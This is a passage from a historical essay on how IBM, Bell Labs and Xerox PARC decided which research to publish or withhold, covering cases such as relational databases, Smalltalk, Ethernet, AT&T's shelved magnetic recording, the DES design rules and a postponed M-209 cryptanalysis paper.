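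### Planning what to publish before the work begins

The committees ruled on inventions that already existed, but Sarasohn, an IBM executive, wrote in 1973 that managers should have a publication strategy in place for every significant technical project when work starts. In the passage, which Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings quote, managers identify areas where publication is "permissible and expected" and areas that must stay restricted for security, proprietary or business reasons. They review the restricted material periodically so they can release it once the reason for holding it has passed.

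Under Sarasohn's plan, researchers would know from the beginning which parts of their work could help their careers outside the company. At Bell Labs, as Bown described it, the decision came when somebody had a paper ready to send. Sarasohn's plan would also make managers justify each restriction and review it later, so a result wouldn't stay secret just because nobody had thought to release it.

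A manager has to guess which results will matter before anyone has them. The periodic review can loosen a restriction that was too strict, but nothing can undo the release of too much information. Sarasohn was recommending a practice, so the passage is weak evidence of how many IBM managers followed it.

### Why IBM let Codd publish

The relational database shows how much can depend on such a guess, and perhaps how it can go wrong. Codd developed the idea at IBM's San Jose laboratory in 1968 and 1969. In the database systems of the time, records pointed to other records, and programmers had to write out the route between them to get an answer. IBM sold one such system, IMS (Information Management System), which arranged records in a hierarchy. Codd proposed keeping the data in tables and letting people state what they wanted to know, while the computer worked out how to find it.

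Don Chamberlin, an IBM researcher and then an expert on a rival pointer-based design, heard Codd lecture in the early 1970s. He recalls the lecture as a "conversion experience" in *The 1995 SQL Reunion* (McJones, 1997), the transcript of a meeting of former IBM database researchers. Codd asked questions such as which employees earn more than their managers, and wrote each one in a single line. Chamberlin could imagine the five-page programs his own system would have needed.

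Codd published "A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks" in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, in June 1970, and more papers followed. At the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Workshop* (2007), his colleague Chris Date counted five extraordinary ones in about three years, and Date and another IBM researcher agreed that Codd had done this work alone. Few people at IBM saw the work's value at first. Irv Traiger, who later helped build the first full system, said at the 1995 reunion that he and others had tried to read the 1970 paper and "couldn't make heads nor tails out of it".

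In *An Interview with Donald D. Chamberlin* (Frana 2001), Chamberlin explained why IBM allowed the papers. IBM treated its work on IMS as proprietary because IMS was a product, but it regarded the relational work as exploratory, so the researchers were free to publish it. Economists would expect this of a parent company, which gives up least by granting freedom to research that is far from a product. But IBM was judging the work as it looked in 1970, and by 2001 Chamberlin described relational databases as an industry worth nearly $10 billion a year.

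Mike Blasgen, who managed much of the later project, told the reunion that both the company and the Supreme Court "basically prohibited" software patents at the time. For most inventions, an IBM committee could protect the idea with a patent and then allow the paper to be published, but for software the practical choice was between publishing and keeping quiet.

### System R and the limits of openness

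In 1973 IBM brought its database researchers together in San Jose to find out whether a relational system could run fast enough to be useful. The team started with about twelve people and called its prototype System R. Chamberlin and Ray Boyce designed its language, SEQUEL, which IBM later shortened to SQL, and described it in a 1974 conference paper. In 1976, 14 authors described the whole system in a 41-page article in a new journal, *ACM Transactions on Database Systems*.

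Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings quote a System R researcher who recalled that "our philosophy of research was to publish our results in the open literature". They use this as an example of defensive disclosure, but it doesn't fit well because the researcher was describing a scientific custom and didn't mention preventing others from patenting the work.

The 1976 article revealed more about SEQUEL than the team had planned. According to Blasgen in McJones's transcript, the manuscript explained what SEQUEL statements meant but left out the formal grammar, the exact rules for writing them. A referee and the editor insisted on the grammar, so the team added it. Many years later, Leonard Liu, who had headed the department, thought this had been a big mistake because it made the language too easy to copy. After IBM had approved one version of the paper, an outside editor with no interest in IBM's sales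 influenced how much of the design was published.

IBM did hold some things back. When Larry Ellison, a founder of the company that became Oracle, called to ask for System R's error codes so that his product could match them, the project's manager, Frank King, refused because the codes were "IBM Confidential". Franco Putzolu, another member of the team, joked that the codes were the only confidential part of System R. The researchers also prepared a large press release in about 1975, but the product division that ran the San Jose site suppressed it. The transcript doesn't give the division's reasons. One likely reason is that a press release would reach customers, who might then put off buying IMS, whereas a technical paper would reach mostly specialists.

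Publishing openly didn't always lead IBM's researchers to talk openly with other groups. At the University of California, Berkeley, Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong had read Codd's papers and were building their own relational system, INGRES. Jim Gray of the System R team recalled that both groups were young and anxious to publish first. He said that after they talked, Berkeley papers would appear that used IBM's ideas without credit, and that the Berkeley group made the same complaint about IBM. Gray's side concluded that it was best not to talk. Chamberlin remembered the relationship more kindly and told Frana that both groups gained from exchanging ideas. Blasgen also had good memories of it. Economists have argued that papers can bring a company's scientists into a research community, but here they also led to rivalry over who had been first.

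### Resistance from IMS

Publishing the research was easier than getting IBM to sell the result. Moshé Zloof, who led a separate relational project at IBM's main research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, told the Computer History Museum's workshop that the IMS developers called the idea beautiful but "just a toy". It might work on ten records, they said, but what about 100,000? The question was fair, and the System R team put much of its effort into answering it. But IMS also earned a great deal of money, which Gray gave as the reason the Santa Teresa laboratory in California, which developed IMS, preferred other designs. Putzolu, who worked there for about three years, said the official position was long that System R did not count.

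IBM lent the prototype to three customers: the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, the drug company Upjohn and the aircraft maker Boeing. Chamberlin thought their comments did much to turn System R into something IBM could sell. Blasgen was less sure of that, and valued these trials mainly because they forced IBM to act.

The first product came from IBM's mid-range computer business, where it posed little threat to IMS. Bob Jolls, a manager who came to Santa Teresa in 1977, was responsible for the database for those computers. Blasgen remembered that nobody considered the existing product a success, so nobody defended it very hard. Most of the laboratory was busy with Eagle, an ambitious replacement for IMS, which Jolls said kept its attention away from his group. He chose System R. IBM then moved the job to its laboratory in Endicott, New York, where it had just cancelled an operating-system project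 and left about 70 people with nothing to do. The Endicott team kept the design and focused on preparing the code for release. IBM announced the product, SQL/DS, in early 1981. When Eagle failed, Jolls's group supplied the plan for DB2, the relational database for IBM's large mainframes.

### What Oracle took from the papers

By then Ellison's company was already selling a relational database. Ellison told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that four people had set out to beat IBM to market "based on the published IBM research papers", and that they succeeded. Chamberlin also says that Ellison had read the 1974 paper on SEQUEL. Ken Jacobs, an early employee, said at the Computer History Museum's session on Oracle that the company shipped its first real product to the CIA in 1979, but he joined only in 1981 and was repeating what he had heard.

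The papers gave Oracle a language to implement that IBM was likely to support. Jacobs said the founders saw how important it was to be compatible with IBM. Gray told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that outside programmers needed a language and found one in the research reports that was as good as any other.

Oracle took little else from System R. Roger Bamford joined the company in 1984 after working at IBM. In *Oracle*, the reunion's session on the company, he said the early code looked as though somebody had only a computer and "a paper that described the language". The System R team had also published methods for choosing the fastest way to answer a query, but Bamford said Oracle's programmers never read them. Putzolu, who also went on to work with Oracle's code, agreed that none of it came from System R.

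Jacobs said that the 1979 version of Oracle had most of the features of SQL but couldn't plan an efficient search and wasn't very stable. As late as 1984, Bamford recalled, customers had to copy out all their data every day in case the system destroyed it. They put up with this because they used Oracle to look things up, not to run their daily business. It was also cheap to run. Blasgen saw a demonstration in 1979 or 1980 on a computer about the size of a carton of cigarettes, while System R needed a machine that filled a room. He remembered thinking "Simple, fast, cheap", and he expected people to buy it.

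A detailed paper gives away much more of a software product than of a device like the transistor. The published papers on the transistor weren't enough to let another company manufacture it, but a few programmers could turn a published description of SQL into something they could sell, with no factory and no help from IBM.

### Did publishing help or hurt IBM?

The people who built System R disagreed in 1995 about whether IBM should have published the work. Putzolu had come to think that publishing everything was a big mistake. Blasgen said IBM would have done better not to publish the early papers if it could have been sure of getting SQL/DS and DB2 anyway. But he was convinced that without the papers the project would have failed, because "IBM would have ignored it". He had also managed the 801, an advanced processor project that published nothing, and had found it much harder to interest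 IBM in it. In an interview with Frana, Chamberlin also said he thought IBM took System R more seriously once it knew that outsiders were following it closely.

If Blasgen is right, the papers helped the researchers persuade their own company, a benefit missing from economists' usual lists of motives. But he was comparing only two projects, and both he and Chamberlin had reason to think well of papers that had made the team famous. SQL/DS also depended on circumstances that had little to do with publication, including a weak mid-range product and a cancelled project in Endicott. Gray added that the German company Software AG was beating IBM badly in that part of the market with its database, ADABAS, and that IBM's European managers were asking for something to sell against it.

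Oracle doesn't seem to have pushed IBM into the market. When a colleague pointed out to Blasgen that SQL/DS had appeared after Oracle's product, he insisted that Ellison had not been a factor and that the order only showed how long IBM took to do anything. If he was right, IBM's openness gave it a new competitor and benefited it mainly by drawing the attention of its own managers.

Because of that attention, IBM soon restricted what the researchers could publish. Putzolu recalled that until 1979 the team published everything that came to mind, whether or not anyone had built it, and then "all of a sudden there was a barrier". Blasgen said this was because IBM had decided it might make some money from the work.

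## How open was Xerox PARC?

While IBM's database researchers were publishing almost everything they did, the computer scientists at Xerox PARC published much less. IEEE Spectrum's 1985 history reported that PARC's researchers published relatively few articles in the first five years, even though people from Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory came and went freely. People still remember PARC as the laboratory that gave its inventions away, mainly because Apple's Steve Jobs saw its software in 1979 and the company went on to sell computers that worked in much the same way.

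That history relies mostly on people who had left PARC. One of its two writers, Tekla Perry, explained why in IEEE Spectrum's *Playing Woodward and Bernstein At Xerox Parc*. PARC's director of public relations blocked the reporters at the entrance, so they interviewed people elsewhere in Silicon Valley. Several of these people were proud of their work and frustrated with Xerox, which probably affected what they said. The history also gives no count of papers, so "relatively few" is only an impression.

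### The open door

Jack Goldman, Xerox's head of research, put PARC within cycling distance of Stanford so that its staff would mix with academics. David Thornburg, who joined in 1971, told IEEE Spectrum that the researchers thought of PARC as a university where they didn't have to teach. At a staff meeting that spring, Goldman asked for a way to tell the rest of Xerox what the laboratory was finding. A visitor who worked at Stanford, and was there only because the people he was visiting had to attend, proposed a computer system that would give each reader either a summary or the full report, and Goldman praised the idea.

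### Why PARC published so little

One reason was that PARC's computer scientists put their effort into building things. According to Alan Kay, who led the group that created the programming language Smalltalk, the founders swore never to make a system that wasn't engineered for 100 users. This meant that they had to be able to build 100 copies of any personal computer they designed, and that 100 people had to be able to use any programming language without constant help. James Mitchell, who arrived in 1971, argued that researchers can't tell whether an idea for a system is any good until they build it, though some colleagues thought that building wasn't research. The laboratory began with perhaps 20 people and built its own mainframe first, so it probably had little time for papers.

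The builders also tended to think that a working program explained itself. Adele Goldberg, who joined Kay's group in 1973, describes this in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Adele Goldberg* (2010). In the late 1970s she visited a project that was using Smalltalk to develop a workstation for Central Intelligence Agency analysts. She was struck that her group had given these users no books or documentation. The group had given talks and told anyone who wanted to know more to read the code.

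Talks could still spread PARC's ideas before full publication. Kay presented Smalltalk at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory in November 1972. By his account in *The Early History of Smalltalk*, this eventually led Carl Hewitt of MIT to the actor model, a theory of programs as independent parts that send each other messages. Hewitt published his first paper on actors in 1973, several years before PARC described Smalltalk fully in print.

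Patents could also delay a paper, as they did at Bell Labs, but Xerox left much of PARC's work unpatented. Thornburg built a touch tablet in 1977 as an alternative to the mouse, and Xerox didn't file for a patent on it. Carl Clement, whose firm designed the Alto's housing, complained in his 2002 booklet *The Alto* that Xerox hadn't patented any of the machine. He wasn't neutral, because he had expected a large manufacturing contract, and Xerox did patent the network that linked the Altos. Most of what Kay's group produced was software, which companies could rarely patent at the time. Patents may therefore have delayed a few papers, but they don't explain why PARC published so few.

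Company caution is the other explanation, and it became a factor at the end of 1972.

### The *Rolling Stone* article

Stewart Brand, who had edited the 1960s counterculture handbook the *Whole Earth Catalog*, visited PARC and several other research centres for his *Rolling Stone* article *Spacewar* (1972). The issue is dated 7 December 1972, though IEEE Spectrum puts the article in 1973. Brand described Kay's plan for the Dynabook, a portable computer for children that nobody could yet build, and the laboratory's general aim of giving computing power to individuals. The article contained little that a competitor could have used. PARC's engineers had started building the Alto only two weeks before the issue's date.

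Xerox headquarters was furious. Thornburg recalled that Goldman and at least one other visitor came to PARC straight afterwards, and that the staff expected them to close the laboratory. Instead, the visitors warned that they would close it if this happened again. Employees began wearing badges around then. When the artist David Em first visited in 1975, there was a guard gate and he needed a pass.

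People who worked at PARC give different reasons for the anger. Alvy Ray Smith, a computer graphics researcher, thought Xerox was embarrassed to have investors read about long-haired eccentrics in its laboratory, but he joined in 1973 and must have heard the story from others. In *Parc life*, the physicist David Biegelsen says the counterculture image was greatly exaggerated. The article also links the tighter security to Brand having wandered around unaccompanied. Goldberg, who also arrived later, believes nobody had properly approved the publicity. None of them mentions a rival learning how to build something.

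Xerox reacted similarly when a public television station in Los Angeles showed a few seconds of colour effects from Superpaint, PARC's system for painting on a screen. The company hadn't authorised the broadcast. Bob Taylor, a senior manager, sat with Smith for an afternoon while Smith erased the Xerox logo from every copy of the tape. The pictures could stay, which suggests that Xerox cared more about its name than about the technology.

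Xerox was worried about who spoke for it and how it looked, whereas a manuscript reviewer checks whether a paper is sound or reveals something the company wants to protect. But the reaction also affected research papers. Kay writes that Xerox severely restricted what his group could publish, just when the group was planning to work with schools and needed to share programs with outside colleagues. Goldberg told the Computer History Museum that there had been a "You don't get to publish for awhile" period, but she thinks Kay took it too seriously. She said the group began publishing more again in about 1976.

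### Did Xerox review PARC's papers?

Xerox can't have banned publication altogether, because PARC's researchers published some papers during those years. The index of PARC reports at Bitsavers, an online archive of computing documents, includes several from 1973 to 1975, on subjects such as checking programs automatically and languages for artificial intelligence. In one of the 1975 reports, Ed McCreight, who had helped build the Alto, described a compact way to index text. He published the method in the *Journal of the ACM* the next year. Kay gave an invited paper, *Personal Computing* (1975), at a conference in Pisa in June 1975. That year he and Goldberg also applied to the National Science Foundation for money to study how children learned with Smalltalk. In an email that Alpar (2002) quotes in *Personal Dynamic Media Article*, Kay says this application became their best-known paper,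 published in 1977.

PARC collected papers from its first ten years in *A Decade of Research*. The DigiBarn Computer Museum presents the book as an answer to the saying that PARC was "long on demos and short on publication". The book shows that PARC published important work, but PARC's own selection of papers can't show whether it published much for its size.

The culture of building things probably explains most of the gap. It affected the whole computing side of PARC from the beginning, while the restrictions came two years later and seem to have affected Kay's group most. Any new laboratory would also have had little to publish in its first year or two.

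In December 1977 the *Whole ALTO World Newsletter*, Xerox's internal bulletin for Alto users, printed advice on disclosure from the patent department, which had consulted management. Staff could tell job applicants only what was already public. They could demonstrate the Alto to outsiders if they used software from the University of Rochester. Consultants and students could work on the machine if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

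The rules were stricter for the Dover, a laser printer that PARC built from used Xerox copiers. Outsiders who signed an agreement could look at the outside of the machine but not the inside. Staff could send printed pages out of the company only if nothing on them identified where they came from or how they were made. This was hard to enforce, since Xerox also placed Dovers in universities. Bert Sutherland, a former laboratory manager, said in 1985 that he still recognised the Dover's typefaces in documents he received.

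The laser printer was close to Xerox's copier business, and IEEE Spectrum judged that profits from laser printing alone had more than repaid Xerox's investment in PARC's first decade. In August 1976, by contrast, Xerox turned down a proposal to sell a version of the Alto. It was thus more protective of the printer, which it could easily sell, than of the Alto, which it didn't plan to sell.

*Access controls (2nd edition)* (Taft, 1982), a memo about files on Xerox's research network, is the clearest evidence that the company had a formal clearance process. Ed Taft, a PARC computer scientist, explained that information was public only if Xerox had "formally cleared" it for release. Everything else was proprietary, and more sensitive material had stricter rules. American employees could freely read ordinary proprietary files, including those of other research groups, but outsiders who hadn't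 signed an agreement could read none of them.

PARC's surviving rules cover visitors and machines in much more detail than manuscripts. Taft wrote about passwords and export controls but didn't describe how a researcher got a paper cleared, and Goldberg describes only one unusually large request. At Bell Labs, by contrast, Ralph Bown told his staff who had to approve a paper and why. The best-known refusal, of a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, came only in 1989.

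### Four ways out of the building

The table compares four pieces of PARC's work that spread widely. The dates in the second column are for the first working version.

| Work | In use at PARC | Described in print | Terms for outsiders | What mainly carried the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | 1973 | 1976 | Patent licence for a small fee | A paper, then a published standard |
| Chip design method | 1977 | 1977–80 | Open to any reader | A textbook and university courses |
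| Smalltalk | 1972 | 1977, more fully in 1981 | Visits by permission; code for selected partners | Demonstrations and departing staff, later publications |
| Alto | 1973 | 1977, hardware in 1979 | Never sold; some placed in universities | The machines themselves and demonstrations |

PARC's engineers developed Ethernet to connect Alto computers to each other and to printers with a single cable. They borrowed part of the idea from Alohanet, a radio network at the University of Hawaii. A computer listens until the cable is quiet and then sends its message in a packet labelled with the recipient's address. If two packets collide, each sender waits for a random time and tries again. Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs spent about a year making this work. Sutherland thought it mattered that Boggs was an amateur radio operator, who knew how to communicate reliably over an unreliable channel.

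Xerox handled Ethernet much as Bell Labs would have. It applied for a patent in March 1975, and Metcalfe and Boggs published their paper in *Communications of the ACM* in July 1976. Xerox received the patent at the end of 1977. In September 1980 Xerox, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and the chip maker Intel published a detailed specification, and other manufacturers could license the patent for a one-time fee of $1,000. This made commercial sense for Xerox because customers would find its printers and workstations more useful if other companies' machines could connect to them.

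The paper explained the principle, but the specification gave the exact electrical signals and timings that manufacturers needed to make compatible equipment. Metcalfe also took some of the know-how with him when he left and founded the networking company 3Com in 1979. Xerox gained a larger network for its products to join, and its partners and 3Com gained a new market.

**Chip design.** In 1975 Sutherland brought Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, to PARC, where Mead gave a one-week course on designing integrated circuits. The course interested the PARC researcher Lynn Conway, who had just worked on a reading machine that needed racks of equipment and hoped that a few chips could replace them. Mead explained design methods that had developed inside Intel, and within two years he and Conway had simplified and generalised them into a system they could teach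 in one semester. Their design rules could be scaled as components got smaller, so a designer didn't have to start again for each new manufacturing process.

Nobody had tested the method widely in 1977, and some experts belittled it, so Conway and her colleagues wrote it up on Altos and printed it as a book on PARC's laser printers. She told *IEEE Spectrum* that a casual reader might have taken it for "a completely sound, proven thing". Conway taught a course from the material at MIT in 1978 and used computer networks to work with people at dozens of institutions. Addison-Wesley published the finished textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, in 1980. By 1985 more than 100 universities taught the method.

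This was PARC's most open release, and the method spread almost entirely through publication. Students could learn it from the book, and universities could offer a subject that had been hard to teach without contacts in the chip industry. Xerox did not sell chips to other companies, so it lost little when others learned to design them. It also used the method to design processors for its own computers. Chip makers such as Intel had more reason to object, since part of the method came from their unpublished practice. Conway believed that without PARC's equipment the ideas would have come out in muddled pieces.

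In 1979, Xerox's venture capital group, which had bought shares in Apple, arranged for Jobs and a group from Apple to visit PARC. According to the Computer History Museum's *Adele Goldberg at Xerox PARC*, Goldberg at first refused to demonstrate Smalltalk because she suspected that Apple would take the technology, but Xerox management overruled her. Larry Tesler gave most of the demonstration. When Jobs complained that scrolling was jumpy, Dan Ingalls, Smalltalk's main programmer, changed the code to make the text scroll smoothly. Kay remembered that the change took less than a minute and astonished the visiting programmers.

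IEEE Spectrum wrote that Jobs conceived Apple's Lisa computer on this visit, but Kay says the Lisa project had already started. In his account, Apple wasn't sure what the machine should be like, and the demonstration gave the project its direction. Apple then tried to buy the technology, but Xerox refused to sell. Apple's engineers had seen what a screen with overlapping windows could do, but still had to write their own software. Apple hired Tesler in May 1980 to help design the Lisa.

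The visit gave Goldberg an argument for publishing. She wanted to release the next version, Smalltalk-80, in full, but thought it risky to ask because headquarters had no particular reason to agree. She argued that Xerox had already been willing to give the system away and had shown no interest in it. She believes her request went to a senior person in the venture group, who consulted Jeff Rulifson, a PARC researcher on temporary assignment at headquarters. Rulifson was happy for her group to publish the whole system, and Goldberg got the permission in writing. Bell Labs had a routine for such decisions, but this one seems to have depended on a sympathetic colleague at headquarters.

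PARC gave early versions of Smalltalk to Apple, DEC, Hewlett-Packard and the instrument maker Tektronix. Each partner needed a software team that worked with its hardware designers, because PARC wanted to find out whether Smalltalk required special processors. Intel asked to join but didn't meet that condition. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities also took part. PARC had to replace its custom characters with the standard set because not all the partners could display them. De Programmatica Ipsum's *Adele Goldberg* describes a disagreement behind this change of approach: Kay feared that customers would limit the group's creative freedom, while Goldberg thought their experience would improve the language.

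The magazine *Byte* devoted much of its August 1981 issue to Smalltalk-80, and Goldberg and her colleague David Robson published a book on it in 1983. Programmers elsewhere could then study the language and write their own versions. Apple had already benefited from a demonstration at PARC and from hiring one of its employees. PARC gained outside testing of Smalltalk, but Xerox never built a large business on it.

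About 2,000 Alto computers were built for Xerox, universities and research laboratories, according to *Y Combinator's Xerox Alto* (2016). Xerox never sold the Alto as a product. The first one ran in April 1973, but Kay did not describe it to a wide audience until 1977, in *Scientific American*, and he wrote mainly about what people could do with it. The engineers' own account of the hardware appeared as a PARC report in 1979.

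By then the Alto's main ideas had spread without a technical paper. University researchers with an Alto on their desk could see how a personal computer with a graphical screen changed their work, and visitors to PARC could watch one in use. Xerox used the same ideas in its 1981 Star computer, which was expensive and sold only moderately well, while cheaper machines from other companies reached far more people.

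Demonstrations may also have helped the maker of an early portable computer. Adam Osborne launched the Osborne 1 in 1981, and IEEE Spectrum repeated a rumour that he had toured PARC about nine months earlier. Pictures of the Notetaker, a battery-powered computer that PARC had built in 1978, were on display there. Its designers had spent a year trying to interest Xerox executives in it. However, the two groups could easily have arrived at similar machines independently.

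### The researchers leave

Few researchers left PARC in the 1970s, partly because hardly any other company would have let them continue the same work. But Kay, Tesler and two other well-known researchers left in 1980. Charles Simonyi, who had written the Alto's text editor, went to Microsoft in 1981, and Sutherland and Thornburg left the same year. John Warnock and Chuck Geschke, who had worked on languages and printing at PARC, founded Adobe. By June 1984 Conway, Ingalls and Mitchell had also left, and Taylor had taken a group to DEC that included two of the Alto's main designers.

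Some felt it was time to move on after ten years. Others were tired of seeing rivals sell things that PARC had built first. Mitchell said they were frustrated when the Lisa appeared, because PARC had better prototypes of such systems. Tesler had met some of Apple's engineers and concluded that personal computers would happen without Xerox.

IEEE Spectrum called the departures an efficient way of transferring PARC's ideas to the outside world. Researchers who left could pass on more than a paper could, because they knew which designs had failed and how to make the others work. Richard Shoup, who left in 1979 to sell a painting system, admitted that it was just a second version of Superpaint, with no technical leap. Xerox sometimes agreed to such transfers. Thornburg got permission to take his touch tablet with him "after a lot of horsing around", and it became the KoalaPad, a home-computer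 drawing device that cost less than $100.

Some researchers left PARC long before a full description of their work appeared. When *Byte* printed its articles on Smalltalk-80 in August 1981, Tesler had been at Apple for over a year.

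## What did the laboratories hold back, and did it stay secret?

Xerox lost much of PARC's knowledge when researchers took it to other employers. Historians and former employees have also described six cases in which a laboratory or its parent company chose to withhold a result, or the details that made it useful, well beyond the usual wait for a patent application. AT&T stopped work on magnetic recording because it might harm the telephone business. To protect future products, IBM kept quiet about its 801 processor and AT&T kept back parts of a mathematical method. An IBM team and a group of Bell Labs researchers each withheld work on codes for the sake of national security. Xerox refused to release a paper on encryption, reportedly to keep a customer.

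### Magnetic recording and the telephone business

By 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, had a machine that answered the telephone and recorded the caller's message on magnetic tape. According to Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, AT&T then ordered the laboratory to stop all research into magnetic storage and concealed Hickman's work. The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives and published the story in the journal *Technology and Culture* in 1993.

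AT&T's managers feared that people would make fewer calls if they knew the calls could be recorded. A MetaFilter post, *The very knowledge that it was possible to record a conversation* (2010), quotes the prediction that this knowledge would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Most companies withhold results to keep rivals from using them. AT&T had few rivals, but it would still lose money if its customers made fewer calls.

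AT&T's monopoly also helped it keep answering machines off the market. Phonograph-based machines went on sale in the United States in the early 1920s, but AT&T's opposition confined them to the private telephone systems of large firms. Americans couldn't buy an answering machine that used magnetic recording until 1953.

The "60 years" in Gizmodo's title is misleading. As the MetaFilter post points out, that is how long the public went without learning that AT&T had stopped the research. AT&T could keep its own work secret for decades, but it could only delay the technology. The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had demonstrated magnetic recording in the late 1890s, and German companies developed good tape recorders in the 1930s, which is how the technology eventually reached America. Clark, as quoted by Gizmodo, also describes something narrower than an order to stop everything. He wrote that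 AT&T refused to develop magnetic recording "for consumer use" and discouraged others from developing it.

### Two results withheld to protect products

In 1975 a group at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights began designing a computer called the 801, based on John Cocke's ideas. Processors at the time had large sets of complicated instructions, many of them rarely used. The 801 had a small set of simple instructions and could carry out most of them in a single tick of its clock. A compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions, combined them efficiently. Researchers elsewhere later named this approach RISC, for "reduced instruction set computer".

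IBM managers saw the 801 computer as a possible source of products, and the group published almost nothing about it until George Radin described it at a conference in March 1982. But outsiders already knew it existed. In 1980 David Patterson of Berkeley and David Ditzel of Bell Labs cited trade press reports of the 801 in a paper arguing for simpler processors. They found the reported results impressive but noted that many details were missing. At about the same time, Joel Birnbaum, who had directed computer science research at Yorktown Heights, moved to Hewlett-Packard and led the development of a similar processor there. By the time Radin spoke, groups at Berkeley and Stanford were designing their own RISC chips.

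The secrecy gave IBM a lead of about five years, but the company made little use of it. Its first computer based on the 801 work appeared in 1986 and sold poorly. IBM had no real success with the design until 1990, and by then companies that used the university designs were already selling processors. IBM published its database research and hid the 801, and competitors made good use of both, so its slowness to make products probably hurt it more than its choice about publication.

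AT&T held back much less of Narendra Karmarkar's work, but what it withheld caused more controversy. In 1984 Karmarkar, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a new method for linear programming, which is choosing the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear formulas. A telephone company might use linear programming to find the cheapest way to route calls over lines of fixed capacity. The permitted plans form a solid with flat faces, usually in many more than three dimensions, and if there is a best plan, one can be found at a corner. The standard simplex method, which dates from 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner, while Karmarkar's method moves through the interior.

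Karmarkar published the method that year, with a proof that the work it requires grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. An earlier method had the same kind of guarantee, but Karmarkar improved on its bound by a factor of about n^2.5, where n is the number of variables. Nobody disputed the proof. The complaints were about Bell Labs' claim that Karmarkar's program solved some large problems many times faster than the simplex method. The press repeated a figure of fifty times. A worst-case bound is a poor guide to speed on everyday problems, which depends heavily on how the program does its arithmetic. AT&T didn't release the program or enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

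Specialists outside Bell Labs wrote their own versions of Karmarkar's method from his paper, and some of these were disappointingly slow. They couldn't tell whether the claimed speed was exaggerated or whether AT&T knew something they didn't. In 1986 a group based at Stanford showed that the method was closely related to techniques from the 1960s, and got competitive results on some problems. Later programs confirmed that methods of this family beat the simplex method on many large problems, though the margin varied widely. AT&T received patents on the method in 1988 and offered a system based on it, called KORBX, for about $9 million. By then, researchers elsewhere had made good progress on their own programs.

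Ralph Bown told his staff in 1954 that patents made it safe to publish. AT&T applied for patents on Karmarkar's method, but it also kept the program a trade secret. It received scientific credit for the published theorem, although other mathematicians could not verify the most commercially interesting claim for about two years.

### What IBM's cipher designers knew

In the mid-1970s IBM designed the cipher that the American government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Banks and other businesses used it for decades. Anyone could read how the cipher worked, including the eight tables of numbers, called S-boxes, that it used to scramble data. But IBM didn't publish the rules its designers had used to choose those numbers, and some outsiders suspected that the tables contained a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the government read messages.

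IBM's designers had in fact chosen the tables to make the cipher stronger. By 1974 they had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers by studying how a difference between two messages affects their encrypted versions. They built DES to resist it. Publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack, which also worked against many other ciphers. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the American government and breaks foreign ones, IBM agreed to keep the rules secret. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, explained this in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994.

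By then the attack was no longer secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two cryptographers in Israel, had found it independently and presented it in 1990, ending about sixteen years of secrecy. They noticed that DES resisted the attack much better than similar ciphers did, and that even small changes to the tables could make DES far weaker. This strongly suggested that the designers had known about the attack, so Coppersmith's article confirmed what many cryptographers had already guessed.

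The NSA may have gained from those years if foreign governments were using ciphers that the attack could break, but it has never published evidence of this. The harm is easier to see. IBM couldn't answer the suspicion of a trap door without revealing the attack, and designers of new ciphers in the 1980s didn't know they had to defend against it.

### The M-209 paper

Dennis Ritchie, co-creator of the Unix operating system, was involved in another such decision in 1978, which he described in a note on the Bell Labs website, last updated in 2000. It concerned a paper on breaking the M-209, a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in the field. Ritchie's colleague Robert Morris had acquired an M-209 around 1970. Jim Reeds, a statistician who didn't yet work at Bell Labs, had separately found a way to recover messages from the encrypted text alone. The three men combined their work in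 a program that could read many of the longer messages, and they wrote the paper about it.

They submitted the paper to the journal *Cryptologia* and sent it to the NSA, asking whether the agency would prefer them not to publish. Nobody had required them to ask, and the NSA hadn't yet set up its voluntary procedure for checking such papers. In response, a man whom Morris called "a retired gentleman from Virginia" took Ritchie and Morris to lunch. He told them that no law prevented publication and that many people in the agency, including himself, thought such papers harmless. He said the agency didn't much care about the M-209 either, but Reeds's method also worked on machines that certain governments were still using, and publication might cause difficulties for some of his colleagues. He asked whether the authors might exercise discretion.

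He made no threats, and he suggested that they might like to consult for the agency, which would let them learn how much more it knew. Morris then talked to senior people at the NSA and at Bell Labs, and Ritchie recalls that neither gave explicit advice. The authors agreed to "postpone" the paper. Ritchie wrote that they all sensed steel under the velvet glove, though he believed they could have published without serious trouble.

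The decision affected the three men very differently. Ritchie regarded the episode as an amusing sideline, and Morris later became chief scientist of the NSA's National Computer Security Center. Reeds, who had the central idea, was an assistant professor at Berkeley and needed publications. A well-known mathematician read the paper and praised it in a letter to the university, but Reeds still left Berkeley and joined Bell Labs. Giving up a paper at a government's request may thus hurt one scientist far more than his co-authors.

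The NSA's objection was narrow. The visitor said the agency wouldn't mind papers about breaking the Enigma, Germany's Second World War cipher machine, or other machines of its type. In 1984 Reeds and another Bell Labs researcher, Peter Weinberger, published an attack on a Unix encryption program in the company's journal, and Ritchie recalled no difficulty getting it released.

Ritchie openly listed the M-209 paper among his publications as an unpublished memorandum. When he asked Morris about it years later, Morris said that the NSA would still advise against publication. The text came out in December 2015, after a postponement of 37 years, when the NSA museum's library supplied a copy. Young (2015), in *NSA Museum Library has provided "Hagelin M-209 Cryptanalysis from Ciphertext Alone"*, adds that the agency had refused an earlier Freedom of Information Act request on the ground that the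 paper was private. Ritchie wrote his note about two decades after the events, but Reeds and Morris both read it and corrected some of the details, so it is better evidence than most single recollections.

### Merkle's cipher and Xerox's customer

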